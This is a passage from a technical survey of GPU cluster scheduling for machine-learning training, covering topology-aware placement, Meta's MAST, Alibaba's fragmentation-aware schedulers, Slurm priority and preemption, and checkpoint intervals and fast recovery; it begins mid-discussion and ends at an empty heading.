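The best choice depends on how the job divides its model. If each group of experts uses eight nodes (32 GPUs), a segment size of eight keeps every group on NVLink, and only the traffic between the two groups crosses the slower network. With segments of one node, the 12 nodes in rack A hold one and a half groups, so the second group is split between racks. If the experts are spread over all 64 GPUs, any split would put their traffic on the slower network, and the job may do better to wait.

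After the job starts with a segment size of eight, rack A has four free nodes and rack B has two. A second job needs six nodes. With a segment size of two, it takes all six free nodes and starts at once. With a segment size of three, only one segment fits, in rack A, so the job waits while six nodes sit idle.

CoreWeave recommends a default segment size of one, because a job can then use any free nodes. For larger segments, it recommends 16, 8, 4 or 2 nodes, which fit together well and leave room for two failed nodes in each rack.

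On a large cluster, software cannot try every possible placement for a job. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), which deals with training on more than 9,600 GPUs, reports that an exhaustive search took over 100 seconds to place a ten-node job on a medium-sized network. The researchers' faster method could place a 512-node job among more than 1,000 nodes. It found better placements than standard methods for medium and large jobs, but for small jobs on a simple network it only matched a basic best-fit rule.

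### Choosing a region at Meta

A company with data centres in several regions also has to choose a region for each job. Meta's staff used to choose for themselves, uploading their training data to one region and running their jobs there. Some regions built up queues while others had GPUs to spare. In the most overloaded region, high-priority jobs needed 2.63 times as many GPUs as were available. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler that Meta built to make the choice automatically.

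MAST divides the work among three levels:

- A global scheduler keeps a single queue for all regions. It ranks jobs by priority, then by how long they have waited and how little computing their team has used recently.
- Regional schedulers look for machines. Each one that has the necessary data and type of GPU proposes a placement and gives it a score, and the region with the highest score runs the job. A placement scores higher if no running job has to stop for it.
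- A cluster manager starts the job's containers and monitors them.

Within a region, the scheduler chooses machines in the same rack or nearby racks when it can. It never splits a job between regions, because bandwidth between regions is about a tenth of that between data centres in the same region.

The regional schedulers can only choose well if the training data is already in several places, since copying it often takes hours. A separate program called Tetris therefore plans the location of data once a day. From the history of recurring jobs, it estimates which data and which GPUs each job will need. It then looks for an arrangement that limits reading across regions and balances the demand for GPUs. In simplified form, each region adds this penalty to the plan:

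(share of total GPU demand − share of total GPU supply)² × overload factor

The overload factor is 0.5 when a region has enough GPUs and approaches 1 as its shortage grows. A region with 25 per cent of the supply has the same squared gap, 0.0225, whether it has 40 or 10 per cent of the demand. With the factor applied, the penalty is about 0.0225 in the first case, if the region is badly overloaded, and about 0.011 in the second. Meta added the factor after its first version treated the two cases alike, although only an overloaded region makes jobs wait longer. The planners also tried requiring demand to stay below supply in every region, but GPUs were so scarce that there was often no solution.

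The first automated version reduced demand in the most overloaded region from 2.63 to 0.98 times supply. Demand also became more even across regions, with the standard deviation of the demand-to-supply ratio falling from 0.76 to 0.30. These are Meta's own before-and-after figures, and changes in hardware or in the mix of jobs may have contributed.

In a simulation, the researchers replayed the same eight hours of past jobs under MAST and under a simpler rule that sent each job to the least loaded region. Under the simpler rule, up to half of the high-priority jobs missed their service targets at busy times. With MAST, the share of all jobs that missed their targets stayed below 1.3 per cent.

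This flexibility required extra copies of data, which increased Meta's storage use by 75 to 125 per cent. Meta considered the increase worthwhile given the price of GPUs. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of jobs usually had to wait for data, and 98 per cent of GPU time was allocated.

MAST finds the best place for one job at a time, so it may put a job in the only region that could have taken the next one. At the time of the study, it also couldn't spread the parts of one training job over several clusters within a region. Meta has since adapted MAST to match how a large language model is divided with how the network is laid out, according to @Scale's *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024).

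### How long a job should wait for a better placement

The decision to wait or start now comes down to a simple calculation. Let *T* be the job's running time in a good placement, *g* its speed there and *p* its speed in the poor placement that is free now. If the job waits for *w* hours, it finishes after *w* + *T*. If it starts now, it finishes after *T* × *g*/*p*. The two are equal when

*w* = *T* × (*g*/*p* − 1)

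A shorter wait than this is worthwhile, and a longer one is not. The speeds from Philly's ResNet-50 experiment give the following break-even waits.

| Running time in a good placement | Two nodes, no competition (98.0 images per second) | Two nodes, busy network (74.1 images per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 10 hours | 1.7 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 3 days | 12 hours | 40 hours |

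Philly applied the same timeout of two or three minutes, with the same number of retries, to every job. By this calculation, a few minutes is about right for a ten-minute job but far too short for one that runs for days. Slurm's tree plugin lets users set a waiting time for each job, so they could enter the break-even wait directly. Kueue's "required" setting is closer to waiting as long as necessary, and its "preferred" setting is closer to taking what is available.

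The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows *T* in advance. A wait calculated from the user's time limit would often be too long, because most limits are overestimates. Many jobs also crash early, and a job that fails after five minutes gains nothing from waiting an hour for better nodes. Long waits make the most sense for jobs that have already run successfully at a smaller scale.

The lab may also prefer that a job wait when its owner would rather start it. A 16-GPU job that would take ten hours in a good placement uses 160 GPU-hours, but 187 if it starts now on two nodes without competition from other jobs. If other jobs can use the free GPUs in the meantime, the lab saves 27 GPU-hours by making this job wait, even when the owner would get results sooner by starting now. If the GPUs would otherwise stand idle, the lab and the owner have the same break-even wait.

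Jeon and colleagues also proposed starting a job in the poor placement and moving it when a better one becomes free. If that happens after an hour, the ten-hour job will have done as much work as it would have done in 51 minutes in the good placement. If saving a checkpoint and restarting takes less than 51 minutes, the job finishes sooner than if it had waited. It also finishes sooner than if it had stayed where it was, because the remaining work would take 94 minutes longer there. The scheduler in *Beam Model Technical Report* can already move running jobs, although it does so to make room for more important ones.

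## Alibaba's shared clusters: free chips that no job can use

Suppose four nodes with eight GPUs each are running small jobs that use six GPUs per node. That leaves eight GPUs free, two on each node, but a job that needs eight GPUs on a single node cannot start, a problem engineers call fragmentation.

Fragmentation can also happen within single GPUs. If small tasks share GPUs, one GPU may have 0.4 of its capacity free and another 0.6, but a task that needs a whole GPU cannot combine the two. Mamirov calls this GPU fragmentation, and uses node fragmentation for free GPUs scattered across nodes. A scheduler fixes node fragmentation by gathering small jobs onto fewer nodes, but to fix GPU fragmentation it has to find tasks whose fractions add up to a whole GPU.

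### Sharing one GPU among several tasks

Many small training tasks, and even more serving tasks, cannot keep a modern GPU busy. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Beware of Fragmentation*, describe three ways to share one:

- Developers can modify a framework such as PyTorch to give each task only the memory and processing it needs. Users then have to switch to the modified version, and some refuse.
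- Software on the node can intercept each program's calls to the GPU, reject requests for memory above the program's limit, and make the programs take turns. Users don't have to change anything.
- NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits some GPU models into as many as seven parts in hardware. This isolates tasks best, but the parts come only in coarse sizes.

Alibaba built its own version of the second method. The smallest share is 0.01 of a GPU, which guarantees a task 1 per cent of the GPU's memory and at least 1 per cent of its processing time.

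MIG's fixed partition sizes also cause severe fragmentation, according to Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025). *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) proposes creating a partition of the right size when each job arrives, and moving running jobs to make leftover GPU capacity usable.

GPU sharing let Alibaba fit more tasks into its clusters, but more users then complained of long waits while they still had quota. On one crowded cluster with about 6,200 GPUs, tasks held 92 per cent of the GPU capacity. The equivalent of 500 GPUs was free, but no new task could start. About 92 per cent of the nodes had less than one GPU left, while 49 per cent of the waiting tasks needed at least one. Most nodes with a whole GPU free had too few CPU cores left to run a task on it.

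On another cluster, 84 per cent of tasks used no GPU at all. They took so many CPUs that 1,200 of the cluster's 6,400 GPUs went to waste. Weng and colleagues recommend moving such tasks to machines without GPUs.

### How Fragmentation Gradient Descent chooses a GPU

A simple definition would count a node's free GPUs as fragmented only if no task could use them. On Alibaba's clusters this measure stayed below 5 per cent until they were almost full, because there was nearly always some tiny task that would fit. Weng and colleagues instead average over all the tasks that the cluster usually runs:

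*F*ₙ(*M*) = Σ *p*ₘ × *F*ₙ(*m*)

Here *n* is a node and *M* is the usual workload, which consists of task types *m*. The popularity *p*ₘ is the share of tasks that are of type *m*, so the shares add up to 1. *F*ₙ(*m*) is the amount of free GPU capacity on the node that a task of type *m* could not use:

- If the task cannot run on the node, because the node lacks GPU capacity or CPUs, all the free GPU capacity counts.
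- If the task can run there, only GPUs with too little free capacity for it count. For a task that needs one or more whole GPUs, that means every partly used GPU.
- If the task needs no GPU, all the free GPU capacity counts.

The cluster's fragmentation is the sum of the fragmentation of its nodes. The scheduler, Fragmentation Gradient Descent (FGD), calculates how much each possible placement of a new task would increase fragmentation and picks the one that increases it least.

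In an example from the study, a node has two GPUs. GPU A is half free and GPU B is entirely free. The usual workload is an equal mix of tasks needing 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 GPUs. At first, only the 0.7-GPU tasks can't use the free half of GPU A. They make up a third of the workload, so the node's fragmentation is 0.5 × ⅓, or about 0.17. Then a 0.3-GPU task arrives.

| Placement | Free afterwards (A, B) | Unusable for a 0.3-GPU task | Unusable for a 0.5-GPU task | Unusable for a 0.7-GPU task | Average |
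|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On GPU A | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| On GPU B | 0.5, 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

FGD picks GPU B because placing the task there doesn't increase fragmentation. If a 0.5-GPU task and a 0.7-GPU task come next, they fit exactly into the remaining space. A best-fit scheduler, which always picks the GPU with the least free space that can still hold the task, would have put the first task on GPU A. The 0.5-GPU task would then have gone to GPU B, leaving 0.2 free on GPU A and 0.5 on GPU B. The 0.7-GPU task could not have started, even though 0.7 of a GPU was free in total, because neither GPU had enough space on its own.

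The same calculation works for whole GPUs. If half of the usual tasks need one GPU and half need eight, a node with two free GPUs has a fragmentation of 1, and an empty eight-GPU node has a fragmentation of 0. Placing a one-GPU task on the first node lowers its fragmentation by 0.5. Placing it on the empty node raises that node's fragmentation by 3.5, because half of the usual tasks can no longer use the remaining seven GPUs.

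### The 2023 tests and the change in workload

Weng and colleagues tested FGD on an emulated copy of the crowded cluster, with more than 1,200 nodes and 6,200 GPUs. They drew tasks at random from Alibaba's records and submitted them until the total demand equalled the cluster's capacity. They compared FGD with five other rules:

- best fit;
- matching the shape of a task's demands to a node's free resources;
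- filling GPUs already in use before opening new ones;
- grouping tasks of the same size;
- random placement.

FGD reduced unallocated GPU capacity by 33 to 49 per cent compared with these rules, making 150 to 290 more GPUs usable. The test measured how much work would fit, not how long tasks waited.

The workload behind this result has since changed. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares requests on Alibaba's production clusters in July 2020 and October 2024. In 2020, about 80 per cent of pods asked for part of a GPU. By 2024, nearly all asked for whole GPUs and about 70 per cent asked for all eight in a node, so whole GPUs sitting free on different nodes became a bigger problem than unused parts of GPUs.

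GFS, a scheduler that Alibaba has deployed, packs tasks onto the nodes that have the fewest idle GPUs but still have room for them. It also keeps interruptible tasks together so that it can clear a node for more important work with less disruption. In a simulation with 2,296 GPUs, interruptible tasks waited an average of 5 minutes under GFS and 81 minutes under a version of FGD that the researchers had adapted to whole nodes. GFS had an advantage in this comparison because it also forecasts demand and chooses which tasks to interrupt, which FGD was not built to do.

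Other researchers have combined FGD with additional goals. *Power- and Fragmentation-aware Online Scheduling for GPU Datacenters* (2024) adds a preference for power-efficient hardware. In *Pack Smart, Schedule Fair*, Ramesh, Chang and colleagues use FGD to choose nodes after another scheduler has decided how many GPUs of each type a job gets.

### COMPASS-ABS: allowing only tidy arrangements

FGD needs to know the usual workload, and it never moves a task once it has started. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *COMPASS-ABS*, try to remove both limits. Their measure counts partly used nodes and subtracts those that no scheduler could avoid:

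avoidable fragmentation = (partly used nodes − fewest possible with the same running jobs) ÷ all nodes

In the example of four nodes with two free GPUs each, suppose every node runs one 4-GPU job and one 2-GPU job. All four nodes are partly used, but the same eight jobs would exactly fill three nodes, so the measure is (4 − 0) ÷ 4, or 100 per cent. If each node runs a single 6-GPU job instead, no rearrangement would reduce the number of partly used nodes, and the measure is 0. With the running jobs where they are, the waiting 8-GPU job can't start in either case. The measure shows how well the scheduler has placed the jobs, and a low value doesn't mean that large jobs can start.

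COMPASS-ABS relies on training jobs mostly asking for one, two, four or eight GPUs per node, sizes that fit together neatly in an eight-GPU node. When part of a job needs two or more GPUs, the scheduler gives it a slot of two, four or eight. A part that needs five takes an eight-GPU slot, and one-GPU jobs use the other three. The remaining one-GPU jobs run together on separate nodes. Each time a job starts or ends, the scheduler closes gaps by checkpointing some running jobs and restarting them elsewhere.

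Zhou and Wu give a proof that at most two nodes in the whole cluster are then partly used, provided there are enough one-GPU jobs to fill the leftover places. With *n*₁ for the number of running parts that need one GPU, *n*₃ for those that need three, and so on, the condition is

*n*₁ ≥ *n*₃ + 3*n*₅ + 2*n*₆ + *n*₇

They tested the scheduler on Alibaba's GFS trace and on a trace from Venus, one of SenseTime's Helios clusters. Parts that need three, five, six or seven GPUs made up only 0.05 per cent of Alibaba's trace and 0.44 per cent of the Venus trace. The condition held all day in every replay of Alibaba's trace and in 86 per cent of the Venus replays. They also ran real training jobs on four servers with eight A100 GPUs each. The table compares COMPASS-ABS with the best of six other schedulers, including FGD and the packing rule from GFS.

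| Test | Reduction in average completion time | Increase in GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Venus trace, simulated | At least 212 seconds | At least 0.7% |
| Alibaba trace, simulated | At least 135 seconds | At least 2% |
| Four physical servers | At least 736 seconds | At least 16% |

The 135-second gain on Alibaba's trace is small. In Duan and colleagues' simulation, the company's high-priority tasks took about five hours from submission to completion, so the gain would be less than 1 per cent of that time. It rose to 201 seconds when Zhou and Wu made the simulated cluster smaller, and fell to 74 seconds when they made it larger. The physical test may overstate the benefit for a big cluster, because it used four nodes, so one partly used node was a quarter of the cluster.

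The design assumes nodes of eight GPUs. Zhou and Wu outline an extension to NVIDIA's NVL72 racks but don't report testing it. The extension treats each rack as nine boards of eight GPUs, although the nodes in these racks have only four GPUs each.

### What each remedy costs, and who waits

| Remedy | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Packing jobs tightly | More competition inside each node; one failed node stops more jobs | Small jobs that share a node |
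| Moving running jobs | A pause for each move, and software that can save and restart any job | The jobs that move, usually small ones |
| Reserving whole nodes | Idle GPUs when no large job is waiting | Small jobs in the queue |
| Limiting job sizes | Unused places when there are too few small jobs to fill them | Users who need unusual sizes, and the one-GPU jobs that fill gaps |

Tight packing is the easiest to introduce. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE that fills partly used nodes first and keeps small jobs under the same network switches. On an 8,000-GPU training cluster, the scheduler reduced the share of partly used nodes from 8.5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The share of GPUs allocated to jobs rose by about 4.6 per cent, and average waits fell for jobs of every size. But packing only affects where new jobs go, so the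 gaps left when jobs end stay open until a suitable job arrives.

Moving jobs closes those gaps. In the four-node example, the scheduler can empty a node in three moves. It moves the first node's 2-GPU job to the third node, then the fourth node's 4-GPU job to the first, then the fourth node's 2-GPU job to the second. A move took about eight seconds on Zhou and Wu's servers. At that speed, the three moves would interrupt eight GPUs for eight seconds each, about one GPU-minute in total, and free eight GPUs for the waiting job.

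Large jobs take much longer to restart. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), on Google's TPUs, reports that the fleet's scheduling is already close to optimal, partly because of defragmentation, but that evicting the largest jobs would be especially disruptive. It therefore makes sense to move small jobs out of the way of large ones. Zhou and Wu's scheduler ignores priority when it chooses which jobs to move, so it could interrupt an urgent experiment to make room for a routine job. They list accounting for priority as future work.

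Reservations avoid these interruptions, but small jobs may wait while nodes sit empty, as evaluations did on Acme. Kant uses a milder form of reservation for serving. It spreads small serving jobs across a limited zone, so that the failure of one node doesn't stop a whole service. If the zone is full, it packs the remaining jobs tightly onto nodes elsewhere in the cluster. This keeps whole nodes outside the zone free for larger jobs.

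### Fragmentation or shortage?

Zhou and Wu state that low utilisation and long waits on production clusters come from fragmentation rather than a shortage of GPUs. Scheduler records can help test this. If fewer GPUs are free than a waiting job needs, the job faces a shortage. If enough are free but the job still cannot start, the cause may be fragmentation, or the free GPUs may belong to another team's quota.

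The strongest evidence comes from a 90-minute stretch of Alibaba's trace. Under all six rival schedulers, the job at the front of the queue was blocked throughout, even though the cluster had enough free GPUs in total the whole time under five of them and 94.6 per cent of the time under the sixth. More than 90 per cent of the blocked jobs needed over 30 completely empty nodes, and most of the schedulers had only 20 to 30. Under COMPASS-ABS, the front of the queue was blocked for about ten minutes in total.

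However, Zhou and Wu sized the simulated cluster to meet total demand at least 95 per cent of the time, so shortages were rare. A lab whose staff always want more GPUs than it has would see a different split.

Duan and colleagues found that 8-GPU tasks on Alibaba's production cluster waited a median of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as one-GPU tasks, while about a quarter of the A100s were unallocated. Fragmentation is consistent with these figures, but the researchers also blame poor demand forecasts and rigid quotas for interruptible work.

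On ZTE's cluster, large jobs could wait a long time even when there was almost no fragmentation. When Zeng and colleagues let smaller jobs overtake any job that could not start, fewer than 1 per cent of nodes were partly used, but waits for jobs of 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs rose sharply because small jobs kept taking the GPUs that became free. To limit these waits, Kant lets small jobs go ahead but stops them if the large job has waited too long.

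Better packing can also recover only idle GPUs. On Alibaba's crowded cluster in 2023, perfect placement would have added at most 500 GPUs to the roughly 5,700 in use, an increase of about 9 per cent. If users had wanted 20 per cent more GPUs than were in use, the queue would have kept growing even with perfect placement.

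## Meta's research clusters: priorities and interrupted jobs

When a cluster has too few accelerators for everyone, preemption lets the most important jobs run by interrupting others. The best public figures on how much this disrupts work come from Kokolis and colleagues, who studied two of Meta's research clusters over eleven months. One had about 16,000 A100 GPUs and the other about 8,000, and both ran Slurm. The 4 million recorded jobs used more than 150 million GPU-hours.

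Meta gives each research project a quota of GPUs. Once a job starts, no other job can preempt it for two hours, so a job shorter than that will finish whatever its priority, unless something breaks. Longer jobs can be preempted after two hours, and about 10 per cent of all jobs ended in preemption. No job may run for more than seven days, so a month-long training run needs at least five jobs.

### How Slurm ranks waiting jobs

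Slurm gives each waiting job a number, and the job with the highest number is first in line. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* defines this number as a weighted sum. With its four most important terms, the formula is

priority = *w*₁ × age + *w*₂ × fair share + *w*₃ × job size + *w*₄ × quality of service

The full version adds terms for the partition, the account, particular resources and a site's own rules. It also subtracts a "nice" value, which users can raise to let other people's jobs go first. Administrators choose the weights, and each of the four factors lies between 0 and 1:

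- Age grows while the job waits and reaches 1 after a set period, seven days by default.
- Fair share is higher for groups that have used less than their promised portion of the cluster. Old usage gradually stops counting. With the default half-life of seven days, 1,000 GPU-hours count as 500 after a week and 250 after two. Slurm measures usage in CPU time unless administrators give GPUs a weight of their own.
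- Job size normally rises with the number of nodes, up to 1 for a job that needs the whole cluster. Administrators can reverse this to favour small jobs.
- Quality of service is a level, such as "high", that a user requests and to which administrators attach a value.

The table ranks three hypothetical jobs on a 200-node cluster, with the factor for each entry in brackets. The first set of weights comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US energy laboratory, which gives fair share 52 per cent of the total weight, job size 29, quality of service 10 and age 4. The second comes from SchedMD's sample configuration, which gives fair share a weight of 10,000, job size and age 1,000 each, and quality of service nothing. In both, the age factor reaches its maximum after 14 days.

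| | Pretraining job | Evaluation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 100 (0.5) | 1 (0.005) | 4 (0.02) |
| Group's fair share | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Quality of service | High (1) | Normal (0) | Normal (0) |
| Time in the queue | None (0) | None (0) | 14 days (1) |
| Priority with the laboratory's weights | 40.1 | 41.7 | 25.4 |
| Priority with SchedMD's sample weights | 3,500 | 8,005 | 5,020 |

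The evaluation ranks first with both sets of weights because its group has used little of its share. The pretraining job ranks second with the laboratory's weights and last with SchedMD's. The experiment already has the maximum priority a job can gain from waiting, which at the laboratory is only 4 points out of 100. It will stay behind similar competing jobs until its group's fair share recovers.

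### Priority tiers

These numbers affect the order only among jobs that are equal on three other criteria. Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with advance reservations, then jobs in partitions with a higher tier, and only then compares priorities. If administrators put the pretraining job in a higher tier than the other two, it goes first with either set of weights.

Tiers can also determine which jobs may stop others. Under one of Slurm's preemption settings, a job in a higher-tier partition can take nodes from jobs in lower-tier ones. Under another, administrators choose which quality-of-service levels can take nodes from which others.

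A low tier gives users accelerators that higher-priority users don't currently need. The University of Pittsburgh's computing centre (Pitt CRC) offers this arrangement. According to its *Preemptible Partitions*, Slurm automatically returns preempted jobs to the queue, but a program has only 30 seconds to write a last checkpoint.

Low-tier jobs can also be large. Durham University's *Preemption* describes an experiment in which Slurm stops large, long-running jobs so that small and debugging jobs can start immediately. The long jobs keep the cluster full, and their owners must save their progress regularly, for instance every hour. This policy suits a cluster where large jobs lose little time or work when they restart, unlike those on Acme.

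### One preemption, step by step

SchedMD's *Preemption* and a guide from Purdue University's computing centre, Purdue RCAC (2025), describe how Slurm stops a job and returns it to the queue:

1. A high-tier job needs more nodes than are free. Slurm lists the running jobs that it may stop, leaving out any still within a guaranteed running time. It simulates removing them one after another until the new job fits.
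2. Slurm sends each chosen job a warning signal and sets its new end time. The period between the two, called the grace time, is zero by default.
3. If the program can recognise the signal, it finishes its current training step and saves a checkpoint.
4. When the grace time runs out, Slurm kills whatever is still running and gives the nodes to the new job.
5. Slurm puts the stopped job back in the queue under the same job number. Administrators can choose to cancel or suspend jobs instead.
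6. Once nodes are free again, Slurm runs the job's script from the beginning. The program has to find its latest checkpoint and load it.

Slurm only sends the signals and requeues the job. If the researcher's program doesn't save a checkpoint or can't find it, the job starts from the beginning. The Kempner Institute's *SLURM preemption*, written for AI researchers, sets the warning to arrive 120 seconds before the job ends. It cautions that this must be enough time to finish the current training step and save the checkpoint.

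When preemption is based on partition tiers, Slurm lists the jobs it could stop, generally with smaller ones first. A second pass through the list limits how many it stops. Suppose a new job needs eight nodes, and the list contains jobs on two, four and eight nodes, in that order. The first pass would stop all three, because the first two free only six nodes. Slurm then moves the eight-node job to the front and tries again, and this time it stops only that job.

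Preemption can still affect more jobs than necessary. During backfill, Slurm reserves whole nodes for a new job even if the job needs only part of one, so a two-GPU job can temporarily tie up all eight GPUs of a node. According to newer Slurm documentation, the scheduler also cannot determine why a job ended during the grace time, so a job that completes its work then may be requeued and run again.

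### How one failure displaces many jobs

A hardware failure in a large, high-priority job can interrupt healthy jobs. For example, a pretraining job might hold 128 nodes of eight GPUs each when one node breaks. The job cannot continue on 127 nodes, so it releases them all and returns to the queue. In the few minutes before it is ready to restart, the scheduler starts small jobs on 20 of those nodes. Only 107 are still free, so the pretraining job preempts 21 one-node jobs to get the rest. Under a rule like Meta's, which guarantees each job two hours, it cannot preempt the new small jobs, so the 21 jobs it stops have all been running for longer than that.

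If every job saves a checkpoint once an hour, each loses half an hour of work on average. The pretraining job loses 512 GPU-hours, and the other 21 jobs lose 84 in total. The small jobs account for 14 per cent of the lost GPU-hours but 21 of the 22 interrupted jobs.

Kokolis and colleagues estimate that these second-order preemptions accounted for about 16 per cent of lost goodput on Meta's clusters. Slurm's records do not show when each job last saved, so the researchers had to assume how much work each interruption destroyed, and jobs that never saved would have lost more than assumed.

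When a job fails repeatedly, each restart can interrupt other jobs. One job on Meta's clusters restarted 35 times and caused 548 preemptions, or about 16 per restart. Automatic restarts usually save staff time, but a limit on them here might have spared hundreds of other jobs.

### The effective training time ratio

To measure what interruptions cost a single training run, Kokolis and colleagues use the effective training time ratio, or ETTR:

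ETTR = productive training time ÷ (time running + time waiting in the queue)

The ratio treats all the jobs in one training run as a unit, so it includes the wait between a preemption and the next start. Productive time excludes start-up and any work that the run has to repeat. The researchers estimated the ratio at 0.85 to 0.9 for top-priority jobs, assuming that those jobs saved checkpoints at the best possible interval, so the true values may have been lower. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes in notes on Kokolis and colleagues that people in supercomputing already used similar measures of forward progress.

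*LayerCheck* (2026), which proposes saving a model layer by layer, uses the same name for a different measure. It divides training time by the total time spent on training, saving and recovery, and leaves out time in the queue. Whether the measure counts queue time matters most for low-priority work, as two hypothetical training runs show.

| | High-priority run | Low-priority run |
|---|---|---|
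| Productive training | 85 hours | 85 hours |
| Saving, restarting and repeating work | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Waiting in the queue | 5 hours | 75 hours |
| ETTR with the queue | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| ETTR without the queue | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Without the queue, the two runs look equally efficient, although the low-priority group waited 70 hours longer for its model.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving usually pauses training, so frequent checkpoints waste time. Rare checkpoints leave more work to repeat after an interruption. Let *δ* be the pause for each save, *τ* the time between saves and *M* the average time between interruptions. The job spends a fraction *δ*/*τ* of its time on saving. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes up another *τ*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

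*τ* = √(2*δM*)

*M* depends heavily on job size. Kokolis and colleagues measured about 6.5 failures per 1,000 nodes per day on the larger cluster and 2.3 on the smaller one. At the higher rate, a job on one node would run for an average of 154 days between failures, while a job on 2,048 nodes (16,384 GPUs) would run for 1.8 hours. Hardware failures therefore rarely interrupt a small job. If the job has low priority, preemption is likely to be the main risk, and *M* should reflect how often it happens.

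The next table shows the computing time lost by a job on 64 GPUs that pauses for one minute at each save and takes ten minutes to restart. Slurm preempts the job without a usable warning.

| | Saves every 30 minutes | Saves every 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work after one preemption, on average | 16 GPU-hours | 128 GPU-hours |
| Restart | 11 GPU-hours | 11 GPU-hours |
| Total cost of one preemption | 27 GPU-hours | 139 GPU-hours |
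| Cost of saving, per day | 51 GPU-hours | 6 GPU-hours |
| Daily total with one preemption a day | 78 GPU-hours | 145 GPU-hours |
| Weekly total with one preemption a week | 385 GPU-hours | 183 GPU-hours |

Each preemption wastes five times as much time with the longer checkpoint interval, but the longer interval is still better if preemptions happen only once a week. The Young–Daly rule gives an interval of 54 minutes for one preemption a day and about 2.4 hours for one a week. If the grace time is long enough to save a checkpoint, the job repeats almost no work after a preemption, and most of the wasted time comes from the restart.

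Averages don't show when a job repeatedly loses all its work. Suppose a job saves every four hours on a cluster that guarantees two hours of runtime, and Slurm happens to preempt it after three hours each time. The job never reaches its first checkpoint, so it can use hundreds of GPU-hours over several attempts without making any progress.

A program can also adjust the interval between saves as the risk changes. *ReclaimNet* (2026) describes a system for borrowed GPUs on a university campus, whose owners can take them back at any time. It saves every four to six minutes when owners seem likely to do so, and less often at quiet times. Over 847 events, it lost 66 per cent less work than a baseline built on Slurm. A simpler system that set a fixed interval for each period of time achieved most of this benefit, and the full system did only 6.7 per cent better.

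### Faster saving and recovery in 2025 and 2026

The Young–Daly interval shrinks as saving becomes faster, and some developers can now save with almost no delay to training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which the Chinese company uses for its own language models. Like Acme's system, ByteRobust copies the training state into ordinary memory, but it sends the backup to another server instead of remote storage, when the network is idle. In a test with 16,384 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a common method that stops training during the save. If a job fails every three hours, this difference reduces the Young–Daly interval from nearly nine minutes to 21 seconds. ByteRobust saves at every training step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent.

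Restarting a job also takes time, even from a recent checkpoint. In the same tests, sending the whole job back through the queue took 454 seconds with 2,048 GPUs and 768 seconds with 16,384. ByteRobust keeps a few spare machines ready with the software installed, so it replaces only the faulty machines. The researchers estimate that four spares are enough for a job on 1,024 machines in at least 99 per cent of cases, excluding rare failures that disable a whole network switch.

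Many interruptions are deliberate. Over three months on ByteDance's platform, staff stopped a job to change its code or data in 17 per cent of recorded incidents. ByteRobust makes such changes on the machines the job already holds, which took 46 to 65 seconds in the tests. Non-urgent changes wait until the next failure, up to a default limit of 24 hours. With these methods, a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs achieved an ETTR of up to 97 per cent.

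Interrupted jobs are a harder problem on Meta's larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on effective training. With 100,000 GPUs, the paper expects a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, partly because the GPUs have to set up their connections again. A ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 per cent.

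Their solution divides the job into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its own replica restarts, and the others keep training. The restarted replica copies the current state from a healthy one while the rest complete a training step. It contributes a zero to that step's update, which leaves the result unchanged, and all the replicas then match again. In an experiment with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three, and the researchers calculate that effective training time rises to 80 per cent. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

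The size of the gain depends on the 18-minute figure. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes if each server has eight GPUs. Restarting the whole job after each failure would leave 80 per cent of the time for training, while the new method's three-minute stalls would leave 94 per cent. The new method would still help, but ordinary restarts would waste much less time than the 44 per cent figure suggests.

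Labs without such specialised software may lose more time. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where setting up the connections alone took 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, whereas Meta's customised software takes about 200 seconds with 98,000. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a goodput of 77 per cent for a pretraining run of 21.9 days. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, about once every five hours, and the median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. If every recovery had taken that long, the total would have been about 17 hours, or 3 per cent of the run, so most of the lost 23 per cent must have come from unusually long recoveries, repeated work or other inefficiencies. *TierCheck* (2026) reduces repeated work by storing frequent small updates between full checkpoints, so a job never has to replay more than 50 steps.

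Faster recovery should also help other users of a shared cluster. A large job that keeps its nodes and takes one machine from a reserve does not go back to the queue, so it does not need to displace 21 small jobs. However, some machines have to be set aside for the reserve. ByteDance leaves its spares idle, while Reflection runs less important work on them and stops it when the main job needs a replacement.

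### What this means for groups with small jobs

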